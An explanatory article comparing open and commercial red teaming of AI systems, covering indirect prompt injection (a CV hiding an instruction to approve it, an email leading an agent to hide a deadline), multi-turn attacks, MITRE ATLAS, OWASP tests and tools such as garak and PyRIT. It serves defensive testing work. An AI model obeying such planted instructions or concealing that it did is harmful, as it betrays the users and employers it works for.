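# Open-source adversarial testing methods for AI systems compared with commercial red teaming

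## What is adversarial testing of AI systems, and what makes a method open?

Adversarial testing of an AI system, or red teaming, means attacking the system with permission to find unsafe or insecure behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. The practice started in military war games, then spread to cybersecurity and later to AI. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise to date.

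Some testers now publish each of their techniques with free code, while others sell testing as a service and keep the prompts, scoring and results private. Knowing what a single test consists of makes the two easier to compare.

### One test, from goal to judgement

The simplest case is a chatbot. Its developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests and has probably built an application around it with filters, settings and a system prompt (instructions that the application places before every conversation). The target of the test is either the model or the whole application. The tester poses as a user with bad intentions and types messages.

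A technique is a named, general way of attacking a model. In role-play, the tester asks the model to adopt a persona whose habits conflict with the model's safety rules. Another technique is to translate the request into a language that safety training may have covered thinly. NIST (2025) lists both, along with Crescendo, in which the tester opens with innocent-looking questions and escalates from turn to turn. Any technique can yield thousands of different prompts. An attack attempt is a single try, whether one message or a whole conversation. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse.

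An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, acts on the output (by running a tool, for example) and feeds the result back to the model as new input. This gives attackers another way in, because they can attack an agent by controlling something it will read, without interacting with it directly. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a system reads and wrongly obeys. It is indirect when the instructions are in a document, a web page or a tool result. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but NIST points out that the user is often the victim of an indirect injection.

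David C describes a recruiter's AI assistant in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The assistant scores CVs against the requirements of a job. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model obeys. This can work because a language model only predicts the next token (a small chunk of text) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks the recruiter's request as an instruction and the CV as data.

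A red team testing this assistant would start with a goal, such as getting it to recommend a candidate who plainly fails the requirements, and a threat model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "threat model" for a description of the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including the people involved. The threat model sets out which attacks are allowed and what counts as harm. Here it might state that the attacker controls one CV and cannot see the system prompt.

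The tester plants the instruction in a weak CV and runs the assistant as usual. A careful tester also runs the same CV without the instruction, because an assistant that recommends every candidate would otherwise appear to have followed it. If the attempt fails, the tester rewords or moves the instruction and tries again.

A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, then decides whether the attempt worked. In the CV example, a rule can check whether the recommendation flipped. Free text is harder to judge. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes three automatic options: keyword matching, trained classifiers and prompting a separate language model to judge. Keyword matching is easy to control but doesn't account for meaning, and trained classifiers struggle with kinds of harm that were absent from their training data.

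Real tests often combine judges. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security firm, ran against 13 models. In one of its 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email in the inbox carries the injection. The attack succeeds if the agent marks an important deadline email as read and leaves it out of its summary. A program checks the agent's tool calls for the forbidden action. A second judge, using a written template, scores the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always include whether the reply hides the attack. Every criterion has to score above 7. Gray Swan chose that threshold based on earlier competitions and did not tune it on this dataset, so the count of successes depends partly on the firm's judgment.

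Testers usually summarize the verdicts as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved with a stated number of attempts per goal. The definition includes the number of attempts because a model can answer the same input differently each time. Dziemian and colleagues instead divide successes by attempts. They count every try as an attempt, and call it a "submission" if the participant chose to send it to the judges. Their 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts, or 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

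### How red teaming differs from a benchmark and from a penetration test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs that everyone runs in the same way. It is cheap and makes systems easy to compare, but its inputs don't adapt to a system's responses. A red team can adapt its attacks, and it usually tests the whole product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), written by Microsoft's in-house team, describes red teaming as going beyond model-level safety benchmarks by emulating real-world attacks on end-to-end systems.

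An experiment in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much this can matter. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. It started with AgentDojo, a free test framework by researchers at ETH Zurich. In each test, an agent works on a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack meant to steer it towards a malicious one. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI tested an agent running on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The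 new attacks also worked in the framework's three other environments, which cover travel, Slack and banking.

This result comes from one model, since superseded, and a 70-point gap is surely not typical. But anyone who relied only on the benchmark would have called the agent fairly safe. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year later, gives much the same reason for the agency's participation in the Gray Swan competition: real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target, so evaluations have to keep changing too.

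Red teaming and benchmarking overlap because red teams produce benchmarks. Gray Swan selected 2,679 of the successful attacks in its competition as a fixed benchmark, which will become outdated like any other. Dziemian and colleagues expect this and plan to repeat the competition with new scenarios and newer models.

NIST gives several definitions of *penetration testing*. In the fullest, evaluators mimic real attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network, mostly by looking for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. A chatbot, by contrast, can fail by writing something harmful without giving anyone access to anything, and the tester uses the same text box as every customer. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* reports that some experts consider attacking by prompt closer to software stress testing than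 to red teaming in the older, cybersecurity sense.

Conventional software flaws and model flaws also differ in how they can be fixed. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can remove the cause with parameterised queries, which stop the database from treating the typed text as a command. David C argues that prompt injection may never have such a fix. A penetration tester can return to check that a software flaw has been fixed, but if he is right, a red team that attacks a model can mostly report how often an attack works and how much effort it took.

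Some researchers think AI red teaming has become too separate from cyber red teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that it should be a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. The paper draws on a literature review in which cyber teams covered more stages of an attack, though no paper described a cyber team exploiting an AI component. AI teams tend to neglect everything around the model. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) also contrasts the mature frameworks of cyber red teaming with a fragmented AI practice that lacks standard methods. Closer ties to cyber red teaming seem right for agents, since what a hijacked CV assistant can do depends on which mailboxes and databases it can reach. It is less obvious how network security would help in testing a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

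### Who does the testing

Official definitions disagree even on who may do adversarial testing. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines it as a third-party evaluation. Read strictly, that would exclude Microsoft's in-house team, which has tested a hundred products. In practice, five kinds of tester do this work.

Open-source projects maintain free programs, such as garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, that send attacks to a target and score the replies. Academic groups invent techniques and build shared test sets, such as ETH Zurich's AgentDojo. Developers' in-house teams attack their company's products, usually before release. Commercial red teams are firms that attack a client's system for a fee, by hand, with their own software, or both. Government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI test models and publish some of their methods.

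Practitioners do not all mean the same thing by "red teaming". In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), two participants from outsourcing firms, which test systems built by other companies, described it as a simulated attack aimed at technical risks. A risk manager in the same study described it as testing in advance to keep the AI from producing harmful content.

The five kinds also work together, sometimes closely. UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored Gray Swan's competition, in which 464 members of the public attacked AI models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and CAISI helped write the paper, so companies whose models were targets helped both to pay for the test and to write it up. Gray Swan hid the models' names from the participants, which guards against bias in the attacks but not in what gets published.

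### Six layers that can be open or closed

An open method is one whose technique descriptions, and ideally code, prompts and judge, anyone may read, run and change. The word "ideally" covers a lot of ground. A test has six layers, and a tester can publish or withhold each of them separately. For the CV assistant they look like this:

| Layer | In the CV test | What an outsider cannot do without it |
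|---|---|---|
| Technique description | The idea of hiding an instruction in a document that the model has to assess | Look for the same weakness in other systems |
| Code | The script that uploads the CVs and collects the verdicts | Repeat the run without rebuilding it, perhaps differently |
| Attack prompts | The exact planted wording and its place in the CV | Tell a repaired target from a weaker attack |
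| Judge | The rule that a flipped recommendation counts as success | Know what "success" meant |
| Target's version and settings | Model version, system prompt, tools, filters | Know whether this is still the same system |
| Raw transcripts | Every CV, reply and tool call, failures included | Recount the successes or overrule the judge |

A finding is a reported failure together with any evidence that comes with it. Which layers matter depends on what an outsider wants to do with the finding. Reproducing it means repeating the test from its record and getting a consistent result, which depends on the first five layers. Auditing it means checking from the evidence whether the tester's claim is justified, with or without repeating the test. Transcripts are the most useful evidence for an audit, because an outsider can reread fifty alleged successes in an afternoon and decide whether they agree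 with the judge.

An AI model that judges test results can be open in the sense that anyone may read its code, even if nobody has shown that it judges well. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly. Over half of those 18 offered an AI model as a judge, but CSET found no discussion in the tools' documentation of how reliable the scores were.

Businesses also release open tools, so asking whether the tester is a business doesn't help much in deciding whether a method is open. Microsoft gives away PyRIT, and garak comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Microsoft's team has also published its threat-modeling scheme, eight lessons, and some case studies. These releases open the technique and code layers to anyone, but they fall far short of a record of what the team found in more than 100 products.

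Gray Swan published all of its competition's evaluation kit except the attack strings. The paper describes the attack strategies, prints the judge's template, names the 13 models, and identifies the three that ran with reasoning mode on. Only UK AISI and CAISI received the complete competition data. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Everyone else got 95 attacks, about 3.5% of the fixed set.

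Those 95 attacks are also an odd sample. All of them succeeded against Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and Gray Swan released them because they had not transferred to any closed model in its tests. They are useful for checking that the kit runs. Running them against the closed models in the study should produce almost no successes and reveal almost nothing about how those models fare against the other 2,584 attacks. Gray Swan has not published those, but it offers evaluation on the full set on request. Withholding them has one clear benefit, which is that they can serve as held-out prompts because developers cannot tune a system to attacks they have never seen. That benefit is weaker for a developer that already has the attacks on its own models.

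## How are open catalogues of attack techniques organised and published?

The technique description is the easiest of the six layers to publish because it contains no working attack or client data. Several organisations collect these descriptions in public catalogues. MITRE ATLAS sorts techniques by the attacker's goal, while the OWASP AI Testing Guide sorts numbered tests by the part of the system they examine. A tester who uses both must still make most of the decisions that determine the result.

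### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE is a US nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres. Security teams know it for ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do in ordinary computer networks. In autumn 2020, MITRE and Microsoft released a counterpart for machine learning with eleven partners, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and the University of Toronto. In 2021 it became ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems.

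ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of the attack, a technique is a way of reaching it, and a sub-technique is a more specific variant. Mitigations are defences against particular techniques. Case studies describe attacks that happened or that researchers demonstrated, and break them down into techniques.

Suppose the job applicant who hid an instruction in a CV first reads the employer's engineering blog to find out which model screens the applications. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, lists this under the tactic Reconnaissance, in the technique Search Open Technical Databases and its sub-technique Technical Blogs. Next she tries different wordings at home on a similar model, which belongs to the tactic AI Attack Staging. MITRE notes that some of this preparation is hard to defend against because attackers can do it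 offline. If the assistant then recommends her, she has reached the tactic Impact. MITRE's description of that tactic covers cases like hers, where a business process can look fine even though someone has altered it to their own benefit.

ATLAS has 16 tactics, 14 of which are cross-referenced to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Attack Staging and AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker gets to use or inspect the model. So MITRE treats an attack on an AI system mostly as a cyberattack with some unusual steps. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* takes a similar position, arguing that AI red teaming should be a branch of cyber red teaming.

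Every entry has a permanent identifier. AML.TA0002 is the tactic Reconnaissance, AML.T0000 is the technique Search Open Technical Databases, and AML.T0000.002 is the sub-technique about blogs. Identifiers are useful because names change. In September 2025 MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a search of old test reports for the new name would miss earlier findings. Each entry also lists the dates it was created and last modified, and the platforms it applies to (predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or the enterprise around them).

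Anyone can download the whole ATLAS catalogue as a single structured text file. According to MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the guide to the repository, the data also comes in formats that other security software can import. A red team can therefore write a short script that compares its tests with the catalogue and lists the techniques it has never tried. The repository includes automated checks, and the website checks every uploaded case study against a fixed format. Such checks can detect a missing field, but they don't verify that the claims are true.

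### Releases and the maturity field

MITRE publishes ATLAS in numbered releases. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the counts for the September 2025 release, and *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, gives those for November. The newest release found is 2026.07. The table takes that release's size from August 2026 counts in two other vendors' guides, Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) and EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*.

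| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | not given | not given |
| Newest (2026.07) | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37 | 68 |

The number of techniques in ATLAS grew by about half in under a year, and the number of case studies doubled, so a claim to have tested a system "against ATLAS" means little without a release number. Published counts also differ in what they include. EC-Council reports 178 techniques and Expel reports 101 because EC-Council adds the 77 sub-techniques. The September 2025 release had 66 techniques, or 112 with sub-techniques, so comparing 178 with 66 would wrongly suggest that the catalogue had nearly tripled.

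The September 2025 release also introduced a field called technique maturity, which grades the evidence that a technique has been of use to anyone. MITRE defines three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research or an academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has been effective in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

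A technique and its sub-techniques can have different levels. In Acquire Public AI Artifacts, an attacker collects the models, datasets and software that an organisation has left in public places. MITRE rates this technique as Realized, but rates its sub-technique about datasets as only Demonstrated.

The field helps a team with little time decide what to test first, and MITRE has since added a filter for it to the website. But it grades only whether something has happened, not how often the technique works or how much damage it does. A technique that succeeds once in a thousand attempts counts as Realized if one criminal has succeeded with it and someone has reported it. A new technique also can't reach this top level until it has been used against a real victim, so a red team that tested only Realized techniques would cover only attacks that have already happened.

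### How outsiders contribute

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study, and MITRE decides what to publish. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe new submission procedures and a move to monthly releases. CTID is MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research programme with corporate members. Sixteen members, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, contributed to the phase of work that ended in April 2026. The programme helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

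In September 2025, MITRE released techniques for attacking AI agents that it had developed with Zenity, a firm that sells security for these agents. Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques from the collaboration. One covers planting content in an agent's memory to influence later sessions, and another covers finding out which tools an agent has and what triggers it to act. The release also included a case study submitted by a user.

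Contributors like Zenity have a commercial interest in the catalogue, because each new entry describes a problem that somebody sells a product for. Coverage therefore probably grows fastest where there is a market. This interest doesn't make the entries wrong, and firms that work with agents every day are likely to see new attacks early.

MITRE also writes up incidents itself. In early 2026 it investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. It mapped the observed attack patterns to ATLAS techniques, drew them as a flow and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on (MITRE, 2026). Blocking one of these would stop several attacks at once. Such analysis is only possible if everyone describes the steps of an attack in the same terms.

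### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

ATLAS describes attacks without telling a tester how to carry one out. The AI Testing Guide, whose version 1.0 came out in November 2025, goes a step further. Its publisher, OWASP, is a nonprofit foundation that works on software security through open projects and gives everything away for free. The guide starts with threat modeling and then sets out 32 tests in four layers:

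| Layer | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompt injection, sensitive data leaks, limits on agent behaviour, hallucinations |
| Model | 7 | Evasion attacks, poisoned training sets, goal alignment |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply-chain tampering, resource exhaustion, theft of a model during development |
| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, dataset diversity, data minimisation and consent |

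Each test has an ID that includes its layer, so AITG-APP-02 is the second application test. OWASP keeps every test in a separate file in a public repository, along with a template for writing new ones. Each test file has a summary, the test's objectives, instructions with sample payloads (attack inputs), the output expected from a sound system, advice on fixing the problem, references, and suggested tools that run the attacks automatically.

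The guide is broader than ATLAS in that several of its tests need no attacker. For example, it tests for content bias and hallucinations, which can occur even when everyone involved is behaving honestly. A hiring assistant might discriminate against some applicants or invent a qualification. The guide also covers whether a company had consent to use people's data, which is closer to a privacy audit than to red teaming. Only some of the results from its 32 tests are therefore findings in the sense used here.

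The four layers also overlap. Poisoning, which means corrupting what a model learns from, appears in both the model layer (poisoned training sets and poisoning at runtime) and the infrastructure layer (poisoned fine-tuning). Stealing a model by querying it falls under the application layer, while taking it from the developer's servers falls under infrastructure. This is reasonable because different people would have to fix these problems, but it makes a count such as "28 of 32 tests passed" hard to interpret, since one weakness can cause several test failures.

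### What the other guides add

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) explains how to organise a whole exercise, which ATLAS and the Testing Guide do not. It covers scoping and planning, then evaluation of the model, the implementation, the infrastructure and the running system's behaviour. For organisations that would rather hire a vendor, OWASP has also written criteria for choosing one.

The testing chapter of the OWASP AI Exchange, an online reference on AI security, is most useful to someone who already has a list of threats and controls, because it connects testing to both. It also discusses which tools suit predictive models and which suit generative ones.

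NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy cited earlier for role-play and Crescendo, defines terms and classifies attacks by the attacker's objective, access and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle when the attack occurs. It is written for researchers and reviews the academic literature on how attacks and defences work. It is a better starting point than the Testing Guide for learning what "indirect prompt injection" means, but the Testing Guide is more useful to someone who has to test for it soon.

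### Who checks the entries

Individuals also publish catalogues, such as the single-author Adversarial AI Threat Modeling Framework. It borrows the terms "tactics" and "techniques", so its entries look much like those in ATLAS.

A framework with a single author can add a technique within a day of a conference talk because no committee has to approve it, and one person can keep the style and level of detail consistent. But nobody else has to agree before an entry appears, and the author decides whether to act on readers' objections. Any risk scores are one person's estimates. If the author loses interest, the identifiers that other people have cited in their reports will stop being maintained.

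The institutional catalogues get more review, though the amount varies. MITRE's staff must approve each ATLAS proposal and state in the maturity field what kind of evidence exists. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has two project leaders and 24 listed contributors, and outsiders can suggest changes in the open repository. OWASP still classes it as an incubator project, its category for young, unproven projects. NIST included outside researchers among the co-authors of its taxonomy and published a draft for public comment before the first edition.

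In all of these cases, reviewers mainly check whether an attack is real, distinct from similar attacks and clearly described. It would take experiments to find out whether a test based on the entry would catch a vulnerable system. An ATLAS entry is therefore good evidence that a technique exists, but weak evidence about any particular test for it. With a single-author framework, readers also have to check for themselves that a technique exists, by following the references.

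### Indirect prompt injection, from catalogue entry to test

Someone testing the CV assistant can look up prompt injection in ATLAS. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* gives its identifier as AML.T0051. The indirect form is the sub-technique AML.T0051.001. This entry describes what to look for, while the linked case studies show what has happened elsewhere and the linked mitigations suggest what might help.

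The matching OWASP test is AITG-APP-02, Testing for Indirect Prompt Injection. It turns the idea into a procedure with an objective, sample payloads and a description of correct behaviour. The tester still has to make four decisions, each of which can change the result.

The tester needs prompts that suit the assistant being tested. The samples in a public guide are deliberately generic, and developers can read them too. CAISI's AgentDojo experiment showed that attacks written for a specific model can succeed much more often. Yet a tester who used only the generic samples could still truthfully report having tested for indirect prompt injection.

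The number of attempts matters about as much. If an injection works 3% of the time and attempts are independent, a tester has a 3% chance of making the assistant fail at least once with one try, 26% with ten tries and 95% with a hundred. Real attempts are seldom independent, because testers learn from what went wrong, so the chance of success may rise even faster.

Testers can also differ in how they judge whether an attack succeeded. One might count any recommendation that flips from "reject" to "interview" as a success. Another might follow Gray Swan's competition and also require that the assistant's reply hide the attack. If the assistant recommends the weak candidate but mentions odd hidden text in the CV, only the first tester records a success for the attacker.

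Finally, the tester has to choose up to two thresholds. If the judge gives scores, the first is the score at which a single attempt counts as a success. The other is the success rate at which the assistant fails the test as a whole. One hijacked recommendation in a hundred might be tolerable if a recruiter reads every recommended CV before acting, but much less so if the assistant sends out the interview invitations itself. The acceptable rate depends on what the employer does with the output, so no catalogue can set it in advance.

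Two reports can thus cite AML.T0051.001 and AITG-APP-02, reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant, and both be accurate, because the identifiers show only that the testers were looking for the same kind of weakness. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripted scenarios that MITRE plans to release as code to narrow the gap between such reports, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

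### Do catalogues encourage box-ticking?

One risk of a catalogue is that people will treat it as a checklist, and the format of ATLAS does not prevent this. A red team could make one weak attempt at each entry, mark the whole matrix green and give it to a manager who takes it as proof of safety.

Some indirect evidence suggests that counting techniques is not very informative. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises a study in which Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and mapped the owners' activity to ATT&CK. The least skilled actors used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The stage of an attack at which they used AI was more informative, since the more dangerous actors concentrated on the demanding later stages.

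The study covers criminals and ATT&CK, so it applies to red teams and ATLAS only by analogy. Anthropic also attributes the small difference to AI doing the technical work for unskilled people. But red teams also use AI and automated tools, and a program that runs one attack per technique can fill in a matrix without anyone on the team understanding the target. The number of techniques covered is therefore probably as poor a measure of a tester's skill as it is of a criminal's.

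Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, defends catalogues against this criticism. It has found that teams *without* a shared vocabulary are the ones that overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, and it recommends ATLAS as a remedy. Expel says that most teams that compare their existing detections with ATLAS find gaps around model access and data poisoning. Neither firm gives figures, and Expel sells a service that labels its alerts with ATLAS techniques. The claim about gaps is still plausible, because a team that has only tried jailbreaks in a chat window would see from ATLAS that it hasn't covered poisoning.

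The vocabulary is less shared than its supporters suggest, though. Akamai uses an ATLAS identifier for exfiltration when discussing employees who paste company data into chatbots, but MITRE defines exfiltration as an adversary trying to steal something, and these employees are not adversaries. Expel's guide refers to "ML model access" where MITRE's file has "AI Model Access", a harmless difference except that a text search for one term would miss the other. These are marketing pages, and the vendors might be more careful in a test report, but a reader should still check what a tester did before relying on the label.

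It is also hard to tell from a catalogue what it lacks. In August 2025 a team could have tested an agent against every technique in ATLAS without testing for memory poisoning, because MITRE did not add that technique until September. Anthropic similarly argues that ATT&CK does not fully capture the tools and activities that make AI-enabled attackers dangerous. A team that completes a matrix has covered the techniques other people have already documented. Finding new ones takes testers who have time to work on the target without a list.

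On balance, the criticism seems right about catalogues used as scorecards, but the reply seems right about catalogues used as an index. Which use a catalogue serves depends on what a team writes in each cell. A tick next to AML.T0051.001 is of little use to the next tester, who could check an entry such as "Release 2026.07, 200 attempts with 40 tailored CVs, 3 flipped recommendations, transcripts attached", which takes only one more line.

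## How do open tools turn a technique into a test that can be rerun?

A catalogue entry leaves the tester to choose the prompts, the number of attempts, the judge and the thresholds. Open testing tools record these choices in code and configuration files, so a second tester can reuse them by running the same files. Some tools send identical prompts on every run, but others use a language model to generate new ones each time, so running the same files doesn't always repeat the test.

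### One harmless test in garak

garak is a command-line program that NVIDIA maintains with outside contributors. garak's *Reading the results* goes line by line through a test from July 2023 that is about as mild as a red-team test can be. It checks whether GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, produces offensive words.

The tester types one command that names the model and the test. Five components then do the work, which garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* defines roughly as follows:

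1. The harness manages the run. It selects the other components and passes results between them. By default it uses the judges that each test recommends, but garak's *Managing it* describes a second harness that runs every chosen judge on every chosen test.
2. The probe supplies the prompts and decides how often to send them. Here it is a profanity probe, with prompts meant to draw out offensive language.
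3. The generator sends each prompt to the target and collects the replies. It also handles logins, connections and retries, so the same probe can test a model on a laptop or one behind a paid service.
4. The detectors judge the replies. Each looks for a single kind of failure, in this case by searching for words on a list.
5. The evaluator turns the detectors' verdicts into a pass or fail for each pair of probe and detector.

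A tester can also add a "buff", which changes the prompts on their way to the target, for example by paraphrasing or translating them.

GPT-2 produced 20 replies, and several detectors checked all of them. The detector for insults that refer to animals found nothing, so garak printed a pass. The detector for insults about mental disability flagged three, so garak printed a fail with a 15% failure rate. The run took 12 seconds.

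Twenty replies are too few to tell these two results apart with any confidence. If the replies are independent, three failures in 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 5% to 36%, and no failures in 20 are compatible with a rate of up to about 14%. Current versions of garak print a confidence interval next to the rate, but only for samples of at least 30, so they wouldn't print one for this run.

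Word lists match words regardless of meaning, so someone also has to read the three flagged replies to see whether GPT-2 used the insults or quoted them in an objection.

### What the report file preserves

garak writes the run to a JSONL file, a text file with one structured record per line. According to garak's *Reporting*, each attempt has an identifier and a status: not yet sent, answered but not judged, or judged. The file also stores the results behind each score. A separate hit log contains only the attempts that a detector counted as successful.

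An auditor needs the full report, because the hit log leaves out the total number of attempts and any successes that the detectors missed. Garak's *report (AVID)* explains that garak can also convert a report to the format of the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection of AI failures, for sharing results.

In garak, an "attempt" is one prompt together with all the replies to it, and NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* gives ten replies per prompt as the default. The failure rate that garak prints is a share of replies, so it can be low even when every prompt eventually works. For example, if a tester sends five prompts five times each and every prompt gets one bad reply, the failure rate is only 20%, but an attacker who sent any one of these prompts five times would have succeeded.

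For this reason garak also reports hit@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k replies to a prompt is a failure, averaged over all prompts. The estimator comes from Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where it measures how often a model solves a programming problem. For a prompt with n replies, c of them bad:

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k replies, picked at random from the n, are all harmless. In the example above, hit@1 is 20% and hit@5 is 100%. For a prompt with two bad replies out of ten, hit@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

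garak also grades each result from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), once on the pass rate itself and once relative to a set of other models. garak's maintainers choose recent models of various sizes for this set, with no more than two from any provider. Whenever they update it, a model that hasn't changed can get a different relative grade. The plain pass rate is therefore the safer number for a record that people will consult in a year's time.

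To repeat a run, a tester also needs the same version of garak and the same settings. The profanity test used version 0.9.0.6, and by June 2026 the current version was 0.15.0. New major or minor versions may not be able to read older report files. An example configuration for NVIDIA's packaged edition of garak limits replies to 150 tokens, which could cut off a reply after the opening disclaimer but before anything harmful, making the model look safer than it is.

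### PyRIT and attacks that adapt

Most of garak's attacks use prepared prompts. Microsoft's PyRIT is better suited to attacks that change in response to the target. PyRIT's main parts are targets, converters, scorers and a store of past conversations.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a long conversation can lead a company's chatbot to swear. The tester gives this goal to a second language model, the attacker, which writes an opening message. A converter can then alter the message, for instance by translating it. The chatbot replies, and a scorer (often a third language model) decides whether the attack has succeeded and, if not, whether to continue. If it continues, the attacker uses the reply to write its next message. The loop ends when the attack succeeds or reaches a preset limit.

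Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, describe this loop in a 2024 version of PyRIT. Its scorers could answer yes or no, give a grade from 1 to 5 or a number between 0 and 1, and the model could explain its verdict. Users could edit the instructions for both the attacker and the scorer, which made PyRIT very flexible but meant that a good test took a lot of prompt writing. They could also use PyRIT to test the scorer itself.

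An adaptive attack is harder to rerun than a word-list test. Starting PyRIT again with the same goal repeats the method, but the attacker will probably write different messages and the target will give different replies. The tester could instead replay the stored messages, but then a later message may respond to something the target didn't say this time.

What a tester needs to save to rerun an attack depends on the technique. Purpura and colleagues distinguish attacks that exploit the history of a conversation, such as Crescendo, from attacks that keep rewriting one message until it works. If the attack rewrites a single message, the tester can save the final version and resend it on its own. For a Crescendo-style attack, a sensible record would include the original conversation, the attacker's instructions and the number of fresh runs that succeeded.

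Microsoft also has a framework, RAMPART, that runs attacks through pytest, a widely used program for running software tests. Its documentation shows RAMPART saving the tool calls and the verdict for each turn to a dated file. Developers who already run pytest after every code change could rerun the attacks at the same time.

### Promptfoo and Inspect

Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, starts from a configuration file. To test the CV assistant from earlier, a user would specify in this file how to reach the assistant, what it is for, which weaknesses to look for and how to deliver the attacks. Promptfoo uses a language model to generate test inputs from the file, sends them to the assistant and grades the replies, often with a model as well.

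The description of the assistant's purpose affects both the attacks that are generated and how the responses are graded. If the tester leaves out the rule that the assistant must ignore instructions inside CVs, the grader may not flag a recommendation that such instructions have reversed. Running the generation step again from the same configuration file produces new attacks, so a tester who wants others to repeat the test has to share the file of generated inputs too.

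UK AISI's Inspect is a general framework for evaluating models, and red teaming is one of its uses. Each test is written as a task with three parts: a dataset of inputs, a solver that determines how the model works on them, and a scorer. For the profanity test, the dataset would be the prompts, the solver would pass them to the model, and the scorer would check a word list. For the CV assistant, the solver could be an agent with access to files and email, and the scorer could be a short program that compares the recommendations with and without the planted instruction.

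Inspect logs each run, and testers can apply a different scorer to an old log. In an audit, a reader who distrusts the word list can rejudge the original replies without querying the target again, even if the developer has withdrawn the model.

| Tool | Licence | Unit of test | Judge | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Apache 2.0 | A probe paired with a detector | Mostly word lists and patterns, some trained classifiers | JSONL report, hit log, HTML summary |
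| PyRIT | MIT | A goal that the attacker pursues over one or more turns | Usually a language model | Stored conversations and scores |
| Promptfoo | MIT | A generated test case | Rules or a language model | Generated tests and graded results |
| Inspect | MIT | A task (dataset, solver, scorer) | Rules, a language model or the tester's own code | A log for each run |

Both licences let anyone run, change and redistribute the code, including inside commercial products. They don't oblige anybody to publish the results.

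### What the research suites add

A researcher who invents an attack wants to know whether it beats existing ones. General tools aren't enough for this comparison, because two researchers can use the same tool with different goals and judges. Research suites keep the goals and judges the same.

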